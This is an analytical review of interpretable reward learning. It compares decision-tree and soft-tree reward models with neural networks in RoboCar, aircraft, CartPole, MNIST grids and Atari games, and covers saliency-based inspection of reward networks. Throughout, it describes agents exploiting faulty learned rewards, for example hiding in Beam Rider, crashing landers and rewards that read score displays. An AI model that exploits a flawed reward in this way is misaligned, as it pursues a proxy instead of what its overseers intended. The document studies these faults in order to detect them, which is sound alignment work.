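Two episodes from late in training show how this affected the agent. In episode 950, the car spent 57 steps far from the goal, 39 at a middle distance and 104 beside it. In episode 975, the car drove straight ahead for all 200 steps, with the goal behind it. Calculated from the leaf rewards, the return was about 63 for the first episode and about 51 for the second. Both were among the top 10% of episodes under the learned reward.

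When the goal was behind the car, ignoring it may even have been the best policy. Suppose that reaching the goal takes 40 steps outside the corridor, at about −0.5 each, and another 39 steps at a middle distance. The undiscounted return for the episode is then about 56, slightly more than the 51 for driving away. But the agents' learning algorithm discounted later rewards with γ = 0.99, which reduces the return to about 4 for reaching the goal and about 22 for driving away.

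The penalties also affected how the agent explored. In the run that Bewley and Lecue analysed, the agent learned within 50 episodes to avoid the two leaves outside the corridor, and it explored less after that. It visited the goal more and more often until around episode 700 of 1,000, then less often.

But the unbalanced recordings can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on simulated preferences over the same recordings matched the pilot. The two experiments also differed in their raters and in how pairs were chosen. With simulated preferences, the algorithm updated the tree after every 60 comparisons and then favoured recordings that might turn out to be good. The survey used random pairs, because updating a tree while dozens of people answered online was too complicated. Bewley and Lecue think the survey would probably have gone better with updates. They also expect more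 balanced recordings to remove the corridor rules, but they report no experiment that changed only the recordings.

### A food region that was too large and a lander that crashed

A FoodLava tree could contain rules about the dot's position or velocity, but the trees that Bewley and Lecue show use only its horizontal and vertical position, so they could draw each tree as coloured rectangles over a map of the maze. The maze is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the true reward is +1 per step in the food region, where both coordinates are at least 8. The survey tree instead gave a large positive reward across the whole upper third of the maze. Agents got through most of the maze and then had no reason to continue to the food. In most recordings where the pilot reached the upper third, it went on to the food, so giving every step equal credit could not distinguish the food region from the rest of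 the upper third.

A milder version of this fault appeared with simulated preferences. The tree's high-reward region was too tall, and some agents stopped just below the food. In another run, where the simulated comparisons arrived while the agent was training, the best leaf's boundaries were 7.95 and 8.06, almost exactly those of the food.

The researchers also collected human comparisons during training, with one of the authors as the only rater. In the first runs, they fixed the tree after 100 episodes, and the agent's performance under the true reward gradually declined as it continued training. In FoodLava, the highest-reward region again extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped short. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed.

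The second runs spread the same 600 comparisons over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander, which gave the rater more time to react to what the agent was doing. The new FoodLava region stayed within the food. The new LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised speeds above 0.55, and the agent slowed down as it approached the ground. Performance almost matched the pilot's on both tasks. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the rater had seen the first fail before the second.

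A reader has to notice each of these faults in a different way. The RoboCar tree contains rules that look odd on their own, such as a reward for facing away from the goal. The first LunarLander tree leaves out speed, so a reader has to think of it unprompted. To notice the fault in FoodLava, a reader needs to know where the food is.

### Trees and networks in a flight simulator

Bewley and colleagues chose aircraft handling because experts recognise good flying but often can't explain why it is good. Their simulated jet had three tasks. In Follow, it must turn and fly in formation with another jet on a straight path. In Chase, it must stay 20 units from a jet that moves erratically, keep it in sight and remain above an altitude of 50. In Land, it must make a safe approach to a runway.

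In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) used a program instead of pilots to choose between flights. They explain that collecting enough pilot preferences for a systematic comparison would have been costly and hard to organise. They spent several hours writing a reward for each task, and the program picked the flight with the higher return under that reward. Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights, and they did ten runs for each task and type of model.

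They measured success by a regret ratio, with all returns calculated under the true reward:

regret ratio = (return after training on the true reward − return after training on the learned reward) ÷ (return after training on the true reward − return of a random policy)

A ratio of 0 means the learned reward was as good as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means the agent did no better than a random policy. The table gives the median over ten runs. The last two columns are for trees that use the 2022 and 2021 rules for choosing splits.

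| Task | Neural network | Tree (2022 rule) | Tree (2021 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did better than the trees on all three tasks, although the gap was small on Land. Negative ratios mean that agents did better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have given agents more helpful guidance along the way.

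The trees did worst on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum. This kind of reward suits a tree least, because the tree has to approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps. The researchers suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complicated, but say that three tasks aren't enough to establish this. On Follow and Land, the 2022 trees predicted the direction of more preferences correctly than the networks, yet agents trained on the trees flew worse. This is further evidence that accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to the behaviour a reward will produce.

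Both types of model performed almost as well with only a quarter of the comparisons or flights, and their performance did not fall much until the simulated rater gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time. The researchers used an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the jet's motion, which kept each run to an hour or less. The type of agent from the 2021 study took about nine hours to get equally good results on Follow, and a human rater would have spent most of that time waiting.

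### Reading the Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues then examined the best of the ten trees for Chase, which has 17 leaves. The true reward depends on distance, line of sight, roll and altitude, and the tree uses all four in broadly the right way. It correctly places the altitude limit at 50, and agents trained on it broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

The jet should stay 20 units from its target, but the lowest distance threshold in any of the tree's rules is 43.3. The distance rules therefore treat 40, 20 and 5 as the same, although the true reward subtracts 20 points per step at a distance of 40 and 15 at a distance of 5. The researchers suggest that too few comparisons involved this difference. The tree also uses measurements that are not part of the true reward, such as the speed at which the two jets approach each other, and the researchers see this as a sign of causal confusion.

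Another fault is in leaf 13, which contains a single step from one flight. That flight was the eighth best of the 200, but at that step the jet was more than 73 units from its target. Because leaf 13 had only that step to average, it took on the per-step value of an excellent flight and rewarded a poor position.

The researchers could find this cause because every number in the tree can be traced to particular recordings and comparisons. They showed the full procedure on the altitude rule, using a simplified tree with only distance and altitude rules. The leaf for altitudes below 50 contains 30 steps from four flights, and its reward comes from those flights' estimated returns. To find out why this reward is so much lower than the neighbouring leaf's, they looked up the comparisons between flights that had visited one leaf and flights that had visited the other. In all 49 comparisons, the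 simulated rater preferred the flight that had not gone below 50.

The same procedure could help a developer judge a suspicious rule. In RoboCar, the developer could list the comparisons between recordings inside and outside the corridor, then watch the videos to see whether people objected to leaving the corridor or to missing the goal. Neither study reports checking a faulty rule this way.

The tree can also explain the score of a single flight. Bewley and colleagues picked one of the rare flights that dropped below an altitude of 50. Its 20 steps passed through four leaves, and a short text lists which rules applied at each stage. The reward rises over the first 16 steps as the jet gets closer to its target, then drops sharply when the jet crosses the altitude limit. They know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a neural network.

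### Conditions that made the faults easier to find

The aircraft trees depended on well-chosen measurements. Bewley and colleagues worked with aerospace engineers to define 30 measurements, including roll angle, altitude and whether the other jet was in the line of sight. Every measurement in the three true rewards was on the list, so a tree could in principle use the right ones. With real pilots, nobody would know in advance which measurements their preferences depend on, and a tree can't contain a rule about something nobody measured. Good measurements don't guarantee a good tree either. The RoboCar algorithm had a measurement for contact with obstacles but built rules about bearing instead.

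Bewley and colleagues already knew the true rewards when they read the trees, and they had designed every task except Pendulum and LunarLander, which came from a standard software library. They knew that 43.3 in the Chase tree should have been 20 because they compared the tree with the formula for the true reward. A developer who learns a reward from people's preferences has no such formula, although someone who knows the task might still notice that no rule discourages the jet from flying too close.

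In RoboCar, the researchers use the tree to explain behaviour they had already seen. They had built the tree before training any agent on it, so its reward for facing away from the goal was already visible, and a careful reader might well have questioned it. But the experiment shows that a tree can help explain a failure, which is easier than predicting one.

Someone who reads a tree before training also has to decide which odd rules matter, because an agent can still perform well when trained on a tree with visible faults. The Chase tree has a wrong distance threshold, irrelevant measurements and a leaf based on a single step, but its regret ratio was slightly below zero, so the agent trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that one of the irrelevant rules, a penalty for moving away from the other jet, may even have helped.

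Neither study tested whether a neural network would have hidden the same faults. Bewley and Lecue did not train any neural network reward models, and Bewley and colleagues compared how well agents performed with each type of model but did not try to inspect the networks. They also did not give the trees to outside readers. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), lists thorough user evaluations in real-world settings among the remaining work.

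## Experiments comparing soft decision trees with neural networks

Kalra and Brown trained soft decision trees and neural networks to learn rewards from the same comparisons, then trained agents on both kinds of reward. They posted the study in June 2023 and presented it at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2024. In an earlier workshop paper, *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, they claimed only "preliminary evidence" that a tree's structure helps a person judge a learned reward. On the full study's project page, they describe soft trees as "a kind of alignment debugger tool" that exposes faults before any agent trains.

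### How a soft tree computes a reward

Bewley and colleagues had to search through candidate thresholds because yes-or-no rules don't suit the usual way of training a neural network. That method makes many tiny changes to the network's numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Moving an altitude threshold from 50 to 50.001 usually changes no prediction, so the loss gives no hint about which direction is better. In a soft tree, each node instead has a probability of sending a situation left, and this probability changes smoothly:

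p(left) = σ(β(w · x + c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of inputs, w contains a weight for each input, and c is an offset. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If w · x + c is 0.4, the node sends the situation left with probability 0.60 when β = 1 and 0.98 when β = 10.

Suppose this is the tree's only node, β = 1, and the left and right leaves have rewards of 0 and 1. The soft output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which isn't the reward of either leaf. The hard output is 0, the reward of the more probable leaf.

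In a larger tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path:

soft reward = sum over leaves of (probability of reaching the leaf × reward of the leaf)

The hard output still comes from the most probable leaf, but a reader can't always find that leaf by taking the more probable branch at each node. Suppose the first node sends a situation left with probability 0.55 and the left branch then splits evenly, so each of its two leaves has a probability of 0.275. If the right branch leads to one of its leaves with probability 0.9, that leaf has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. It determines the hard output even though the left branch was more probable at the first node.

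Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the designer lists the permitted rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. The soft output uses the probability-weighted average of these rewards, while the hard output uses the most probable one. For an interpolation leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them. With limits of 0 and 3, a leaf that puts a third of its weight on the maximum has a reward of 1 under both outputs.

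Training adjusts all the nodes and leaves together to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, and it uses the soft output throughout. The hard output can therefore rank two clips the other way round. Take the one-node tree again and two clips of 25 steps:

- In one clip, every step goes left with probability 0.6. The soft total is 10 and the hard total is 0.
- In the other, 20 steps go left with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.4. The soft total is 20 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 = 5, and the hard total is also 5.

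A person who preferred the first clip would agree with the soft output and disagree with the hard one. Training would not penalize this disagreement, because the loss doesn't depend on the hard output.

### Seeing what a node responds to

How a person reads a node depends on its inputs. In CartPole, the reward model receives only the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could draw each node as a heatmap, with position on one axis, angle on the other and colour showing the probability of taking the left branch. The heatmap shows the node's response to every possible input.

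For small images, they started with a blank picture, switched each pixel on and off, and recorded how much the probability changed. This produced a heatmap in the shape of the image. Each node in these trees adds up weighted pixels, so the heatmap is close to a picture of the node's weights.

Atari screens need more complicated nodes. Each one passes the four video frames through a layer of image filters before computing the weighted sum, which makes it a small neural network. For these nodes, the researchers used synthetic traces. They took many real game states, computed the node's probability of sending each one left, sorted the states from highest to lowest probability, and looked for what changed along the sequence. The Atari figures show only the first and last states.

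A reader still has to work out what the states at one end have in common. If they show many missing bricks, for instance, they probably also come from late in a game, and the node might be responding to anything that changes during a game. The reader also learns little from a pair of extreme states about the situations in between, where an agent may spend most of its time.

### CartPole: a missing rule about the track

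For CartPole, a program used the true reward to compare pairs of 20-step clips of randomly moving carts. This reward is 1 for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The researchers used 2,000 pairs for training and 200 more for checking. Their tree had three nodes and four class leaves with possible rewards of 0 and 1, and the neural network had two layers of 16 units.

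They then ran reinforcement learning with the cart starting either near the centre of the track or between 2.35 and 2.45 units from it. The table gives the average true return over ten agents, out of a possible 200. It also gives the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Reward used to train the agent | Middle start: mean | Middle start: interquartile mean | Edge start: mean | Edge start: interquartile mean |
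|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 200.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 179.5 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |

The network's average from the middle start is lower partly because three of its ten agents seem to have learned the task and then forgotten it.

The tree's heatmaps show why its agents did so badly from the edge. The colours change mainly with the pole's angle, and no node has a clear boundary near 2.4 units.

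Kalra and Brown's claim that only the tree showed this fault before training is hard to accept for CartPole. If the network took the same two inputs as the tree, a heatmap of its output would show whether the reward fell beyond 2.4 units, whatever the network's internal structure, and a reader wouldn't have to combine three nodes and four leaves. The study reports no such plot. With either model, the reader has to know that the track matters to notice that the reward leaves it out.

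### Grids of handwritten digits

The next test used grids in which each square contains an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The true reward for a square is the value of its digit. A 5-by-5 grid used the digits 0 to 3 and a tree with three nodes, while a 10-by-10 grid used all ten digits and a tree four levels deep, with 15 nodes. The table gives agents' average returns over 100 grids as a percentage of the best possible return.

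| Digits | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

Class leaves did poorly on both grids. On the smaller one, their hard output was always 0 or 3, although Kalra and Brown had also allowed 1 and 2 and tried several ways to make the leaves specialise. Interpolation leaves came close to the network's performance, and they used these for the Atari games.

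The three-node tree with interpolation leaves is easy to read. Its first node sends 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right, and the two nodes below separate the digits in each pair. The larger tree has only four levels and also performed well. But the researchers who built it found it hard to say exactly how it sorts the digits, even though they knew the correct reward for every image. Its first node roughly separates upright strokes from curves, so a 2, 3, 5 or 8 may go left or right depending on the handwriting.

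### Breakout: a reward for missing bricks

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by knocking bricks out. When Kalra and Brown tried to make traces for their first tree, which had three nodes and four leaves, they found that no state ever reached two of the leaves. They trained another tree with an added penalty for each node:

penalty = −λ × (0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α))

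Here α is the share of states reaching the node that it sends left, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69λ, when the node sends half the states each way, and rises to 2.3λ if it sends 99% of them left. The penalty encourages the tree to use all its leaves, but it could discourage useful rules about rare events. For example, if one state in 20 shows a hit, a node that separates hits from everything else has a penalty of 1.5λ.

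The traces showed that both trees assign a higher reward to states with more missing bricks. The researchers found no sign that either tree detected when the ball hits a brick. They describe this as causal confusion and as another silent misalignment, since an agent has to hit bricks to reach a state where many are missing.

The difference could matter for a much better agent. In the Atari game, clearing the first wall brings up a new one. A reward based on how many bricks are missing would then drop to its lowest level, so an agent might do better by leaving the last brick standing and keeping the ball in play. The agents in this study didn't play well enough to face that choice.

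How the clips were chosen may help explain the fault. The recordings came from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method called T-REX. T-REX learns a neural-network reward from a few recordings ranked from worst to best, in order to train an agent that beats the best of them. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by the true score.

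T-REX cuts the recordings into clips and labels a clip as better if it comes from a better game, even if nothing happens in it. When Brown and colleagues paired two clips, they required the one from the better game to start no earlier than the other. They found that this improved performance and say it encourages a reward that increases as the game progresses. In Breakout, a later clip usually shows more missing bricks. If Kalra and Brown kept the same pairing rule, the training data would have encouraged both the tree and the network to reward missing bricks.

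### Beam Rider: a yellow flash with two meanings

In Beam Rider, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching enemies. The first node of Kalra and Brown's tree sends states left if the agent hits an enemy and right if it misses. On the left branch, the next node sends a state to a leaf worth 1.0 if a shot looks about to hit, but to a leaf worth 0 if the shot has already hit.

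The screen flashes yellow when the player destroys an enemy. The researchers investigated the odd rule and found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. They concluded that the reward model had associated the flash with losing a life, so it gave the same low reward to a kill. The traces from the tree trained with the penalty showed a similar fault.

Agents from several training runs hid at one end of the screen without firing, whether their rewards came from a soft decision tree or from the T-REX network.

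The traces show a reward that any Beam Rider player would call wrong, but it is harder to predict from that reward that the agent would hide. An agent that learned to avoid every yellow flash might well stop shooting. But the same node gives the highest reward to states where a shot is about to hit, which could encourage the agent to fire as often as possible. As in the shooting game, the outcome also depends on the reward for quiet states and the risk of losing a life while playing actively. The study reports no prediction made before training, so although the traces revealed a faulty reward, there is no evidence that they also revealed the behaviour that followed.

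### How the Atari agents scored

The table gives average scores under the game's true rules for the ten agents trained on each reward. Each agent played 100 episodes, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Reward | Breakout: mean | Breakout: interquartile mean | Beam Rider: mean | Beam Rider: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
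| Tree, hard output | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard output | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
| T-REX network | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

By interquartile mean, the network did best in both games, and the best tree result in each came from a soft output. The penalty helped the soft output in Breakout but hurt it in Beam Rider. Kalra and Brown conclude that soft outputs lead to the best performance, but the pattern is weaker than this suggests. The hard output did worse in three of the four comparisons by interquartile mean, but in only two by ordinary mean. Most of the trees' standard deviations are larger than their averages, so with ten agents per reward, many of these differences could be due to chance.

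The Beam Rider scores also show that not all agents hid. An agent that never fires can't destroy an enemy, but the network's agents averaged 323.1 points, with an interquartile mean of 254.9, so at least some of them must have fired. The hard output of the tree with the penalty had an interquartile mean of 7.6, which seems much more consistent with the behaviour the researchers described.

### Did the training set-up contribute?

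T-REX had done far better five years earlier. Both studies used recordings from the same collection and a reward network with four layers of image filters followed by a layer of 64 units.

| | Brown and colleagues | Kalra and Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO | A2C |
| Training | 50 million frames | 10 million steps |
| Score reported | Best of 3 agents | Average of 10 agents |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 58.3 |
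| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 323.1 |

The recordings used to train the 2019 reward averaged 686 points in Beam Rider, and the best scored 1,332. The 2019 agent scored more than twice as much as the best recording, while the later agents averaged less than half the recordings' average score.

Reporting the best of three agents makes the 2019 result look better, but it can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap, since a score of 3,335.7 is about nine standard deviations above the later average. The amounts of training are hard to compare. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so 10 million steps may correspond to 40 million frames, not far from the earlier 50 million. But if the 2019 paper counted each agent step as a frame, its agents trained five times as long.

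The two learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, are standard, and A2C can learn Beam Rider in 10 million steps. *A2C Agent playing BeamRiderNoFrameskip-v4*, a trained agent from Stable-Baselines3, the software library that Kalra and Brown used, averages 2,954.6 points after that much training. This agent learned from the game's own score, so it shows that A2C works with a good reward, but A2C may still perform worse than PPO with an imperfect one.

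Labelling errors don't seem to explain the gap either. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare the recordings. For Beam Rider, the workers' majority choices agreed with the true score only 63% of the time, yet the best agent trained on the resulting reward scored 3,457.2.

The shooting game showed that a positive reward on every step can encourage hiding. Kalra and Brown's tree rewards all lay between 0 and 1. But the 2019 study also mapped the network's rewards into that range before training agents, and its best agent still learned to attack.

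The later network may have learned a worse reward, or it may have learned a similar one that A2C failed to use well. A developer could help separate these explanations by comparing the network's total reward for a recording of a hiding agent with its total for a recording of a competent player. If hiding has the higher total, the reward is wrong; otherwise, the agent has failed to find a better policy. Training PPO agents on the later reward would also test whether A2C was the problem. Kalra and Brown report neither test, although they treat the agents' behaviour as evidence that the network's reward was misaligned.

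### Could the network have shown the same faults?

A trace sorts game states by the probability at one node of a tree, but a researcher can sort them just as well by a neural network's final output. Brown and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they searched their recordings for the states with the highest and lowest predicted reward in each game. They also mapped which parts of the screen affected the predicted reward.

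In Breakout, the state with the highest reward had many missing bricks, and the state with the lowest reward had none missing. Kalra and Brown later saw the same pattern in their trees, so a simple check of a network had revealed it years before the tree did. The 2019 paper, which Brown also co-wrote, presents its pictures as a sign that the networks had learned relevant features, while the 2024 paper calls the pattern a misalignment.

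In Beam Rider, the 2019 network gave its highest reward to a state where the player destroys an enemy and its lowest to one where the player loses a life. Both rankings are correct, and the agent trained on this network played well. Nobody has shown that this network confused the two kinds of yellow flash. The later network might have confused them, but Kalra and Brown do not report sorting its outputs. They claim that the tree revealed a fault that was hidden in the network, but they assume that the network had this fault.

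Looking at only the two most extreme states could miss this fault. If a network gave kills and lost lives the same low reward, the lowest state might show a lost life and look sensible. The tree's second node made the fault easier to notice because it separated a shot about to hit from one that had already hit. A person could get similar information from a network by comparing its scores for states just before and just after a kill, but would have to think of doing so. This may be an advantage of the tree, but the study doesn't measure it.

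The 2019 pictures for other games show that the method can work unevenly. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, the network gave the highest reward to a state with no immediate threats, which might have alerted a careful reader to excessive caution. In Hero, the researchers found the highest-reward state hard to interpret, and the agent scored 0. They also plotted the networks' predicted returns against the true scores of many recordings, and concluded that the Pong network had learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. This check needs the true score, so a developer who has only preferences can't use it.

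The people who read the trees had built them and knew the correct rewards. For CartPole, they also knew that the clips contained little information about the track. They didn't ask outside readers to find the faults, and they didn't mix faulty trees with sound ones to measure how often readers raised false alarms.

Kalra and Brown suggest a fairer comparison, in which a researcher would train a soft tree to imitate a neural-network reward model with a known fault, a process called distillation. If the tree imitated the network closely enough, the two models would give nearly the same rewards, so any difference in what readers found would come from the form of the model. But the researcher would first have to check that the tree had copied the fault.

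### Rewards that are traceable and rewards that are trainable

With the hard output, a person can trace each reward to one leaf and the few decisions that lead to it. But hard rewards did worse in the Atari games, and Kalra and Brown suspect the rewards were too sparse, so the agent had few changes to learn from.

The one-node tree shows how this could happen. If an agent gradually improves, so that the probability of the leaf worth 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the soft reward rises too, but the hard reward stays at 0 because it changes only when the probability passes 0.5. A learning algorithm that explores by small changes in behaviour might never reach that point. The problem depends on the task. Hard rewards worked perfectly from the usual start in CartPole, and they reduced performance by only a few percentage points with interpolation leaves in the digit grids.

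A developer can still inspect a tree's nodes and then train agents on its soft output. Kalra and Brown found the Beam Rider fault from the traces of individual nodes, without tracing any particular reward. But the agent responds to a blend of leaves, and a developer who understands every node may still misjudge how the leaves combine into a reward.

Researchers have tried using soft trees as policies to combine easy training with readable results. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes policies that are trained as soft trees and then converted into ordinary decision trees. These earned up to seven times the average reward of a decision tree learned directly from a batch of data. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a soft tree to decide on bridge maintenance.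 Training gradually sharpens the tree's decisions, which has the same effect as increasing β, and the researchers then convert the tree into hard rules and prune it. They warn that the soft tree must already be sharp before this conversion to keep its performance.

The same procedure would solve only part of the problem for rewards. With a high β, the soft and hard outputs would nearly always agree, so the hard output would no longer reverse preferences that the soft output gets right. But unlike a policy, a reward model still has to train an agent after its designer freezes it, and a sharpened reward would have the same sudden steps that seem to make hard outputs difficult to learn from.

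Growing the tree gradually might help with its size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) copied a trained heating controller into soft trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 nodes. Some were full trees, with every branch the same length, and others grew step by step and could be lopsided. With enough nodes, the lopsided trees came closer to the original controller than full trees of the same size. They also avoided a source of instability in full trees, where a change near the top alters which situations reach the nodes below. Growing reward models gradually might avoid unused leaves like those in the Breakout tree, but these experiments also tested policies rather than reward models.

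Other recent work does not use trees. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rewards as computer code and improve them over many rounds. It learns from recordings of expert behaviour instead of the comparisons used by Kalra and Brown. A reader can follow the code line by line, and the code can return a smooth quantity such as the distance to a goal, so the reward needn't change in sudden steps as a tree's does. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) bases the reward for language models on explicit intermediate concepts.

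Better feedback might prevent some of these faults. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) add a stated reason to each preference so that the reward model relies less on accidental patterns. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions change. In Beam Rider, a rater could say that one clip was better because the player destroyed an enemy. This would give the model some evidence that a yellow flash after a successful shot is a good sign.

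## Inspecting neural-network reward models before training an agent

Researchers cannot read a neural network's reward function the way Bewley and Lecue read their eight-leaf tree, but if they have the network, they can get its score for any input, real or invented, with very little computation. The main inspection methods rely on this. Most date from 2019 to 2024 and have been tested mainly in small grid worlds, video games and robot simulators.

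Michaud and colleagues argue that a reward function may be easier to understand than the agent trained on it, just as a passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will reach the airport without knowing which turn the driver will take next. They expect agents to become much more complicated while human aims stay about as complicated as they are now. However, a neural network's approximation of those aims can be more complicated than the aims themselves.

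### Slopes, blurring and invented inputs

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward R would change if one input xᵢ changed slightly, which is the slope ∂R/∂xᵢ. A saliency map shows the size of this slope for every pixel or measurement. An occlusion map shows the effect of larger areas. The researcher blurs one patch of the image, records how much the reward changes, and repeats this across the whole image. Occlusion maps suit Atari screens, where a single pixel rarely matters.

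Both kinds of map show where the network is sensitive but not what rule it follows. Michaud and colleagues therefore used maps to form a hypothesis and counterfactual inputs to test it. These inputs are situations that the researcher makes by hand, often ones that could never occur in the recordings. They also tried several more elaborate saliency methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

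### A reward for not seeing the goal

Their clearest example is a grid world in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network on recordings of an expert agent to reproduce the true reward directly. This is easier than learning from preferences, because the network receives the true reward for every step.

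The network takes two images, from before and after each step. The true rule needs both, because the first image shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. But the slopes were large only for the second image. Since the agent hides the goal by covering it, the researchers guessed that the network output 1 whenever the second image showed no goal and 0 otherwise.

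They tested the guess with three invented steps:

| Invented step | Correct reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | A large negative number |

The network had in effect learned a penalty for visible goals. Held-out recordings from the same grid world would not reveal this, because each one contains exactly one goal.

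However, the fault did little harm when Michaud and colleagues trained agents in a new grid world with a goal in both corners. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative rewards otherwise, so reaching a goal still earned the most, and the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers say the same fault would be disastrous in a world where touching some object removed every goal, because the agent would go straight to that object instead of a goal.

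### A reward that read the score

In the Atari games, Michaud and colleagues again trained networks on the true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Occlusion maps for Breakout showed that the network was most sensitive to the position of the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, it was most sensitive to the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help predict the reward.

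When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout rewards stayed the same and the Seaquest rewards became much noisier. They then trained agents with and without the display, using networks that had learned with it:

| Game | Score display | Return after training on true reward | Return after training on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
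| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps correctly identified which reward would change, but not which agent would perform worse. Removing the display from Seaquest disrupted the reward, yet the agent's performance moved closer to that of an agent trained on the true reward. This difference could be due to chance, since there is only one return for each condition and no measure of spread between runs. All four agents trained on a learned reward did far worse than their counterparts trained on the true reward. Unlike the grid-world results, the Atari results therefore don't show that a reward with altered outputs still produces a good policy.

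Michaud and colleagues explain why these methods can raise false alarms. Saliency methods weight every change in the reward equally, but doubling all rewards does not change the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely.

### How easily a map becomes a story

A person has to interpret a saliency map, and the interpretation can be wrong or impossible to test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how to disprove it.

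They also tested some explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, agents appear to aim the ball through a gap in the bricks, and the gap often stands out on saliency maps. If the agent had learned to look for gaps, the gap should still stand out when the researchers move the bricks sideways. It stood out more when they moved the bricks right and less when they moved them left, so the map also depended on location.

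In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the score display often stood out as much as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the maps hardly changed. Changes in the maps were only weakly correlated with changes in performance (0.04 to 0.27).

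These experiments concern networks that choose actions, but the same risk applies to reward models. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove. The "no goal visible" hypothesis meets this standard because it predicted wrong rewards for specific inputs before anyone had scored them.

### Faults that high accuracy conceals

The rewards that produced the spinning arm and the misplaced spoon were learned from preferences, as most rewards for complex tasks are. Tien and colleagues made their recordings by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert agent's actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label which recording was better in every possible pair among 324 recordings. In a third task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The reward network predicted 92.8% of held-back comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on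 it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% when trained on the true reward.

They then changed one condition at a time to see what made such faults worse.

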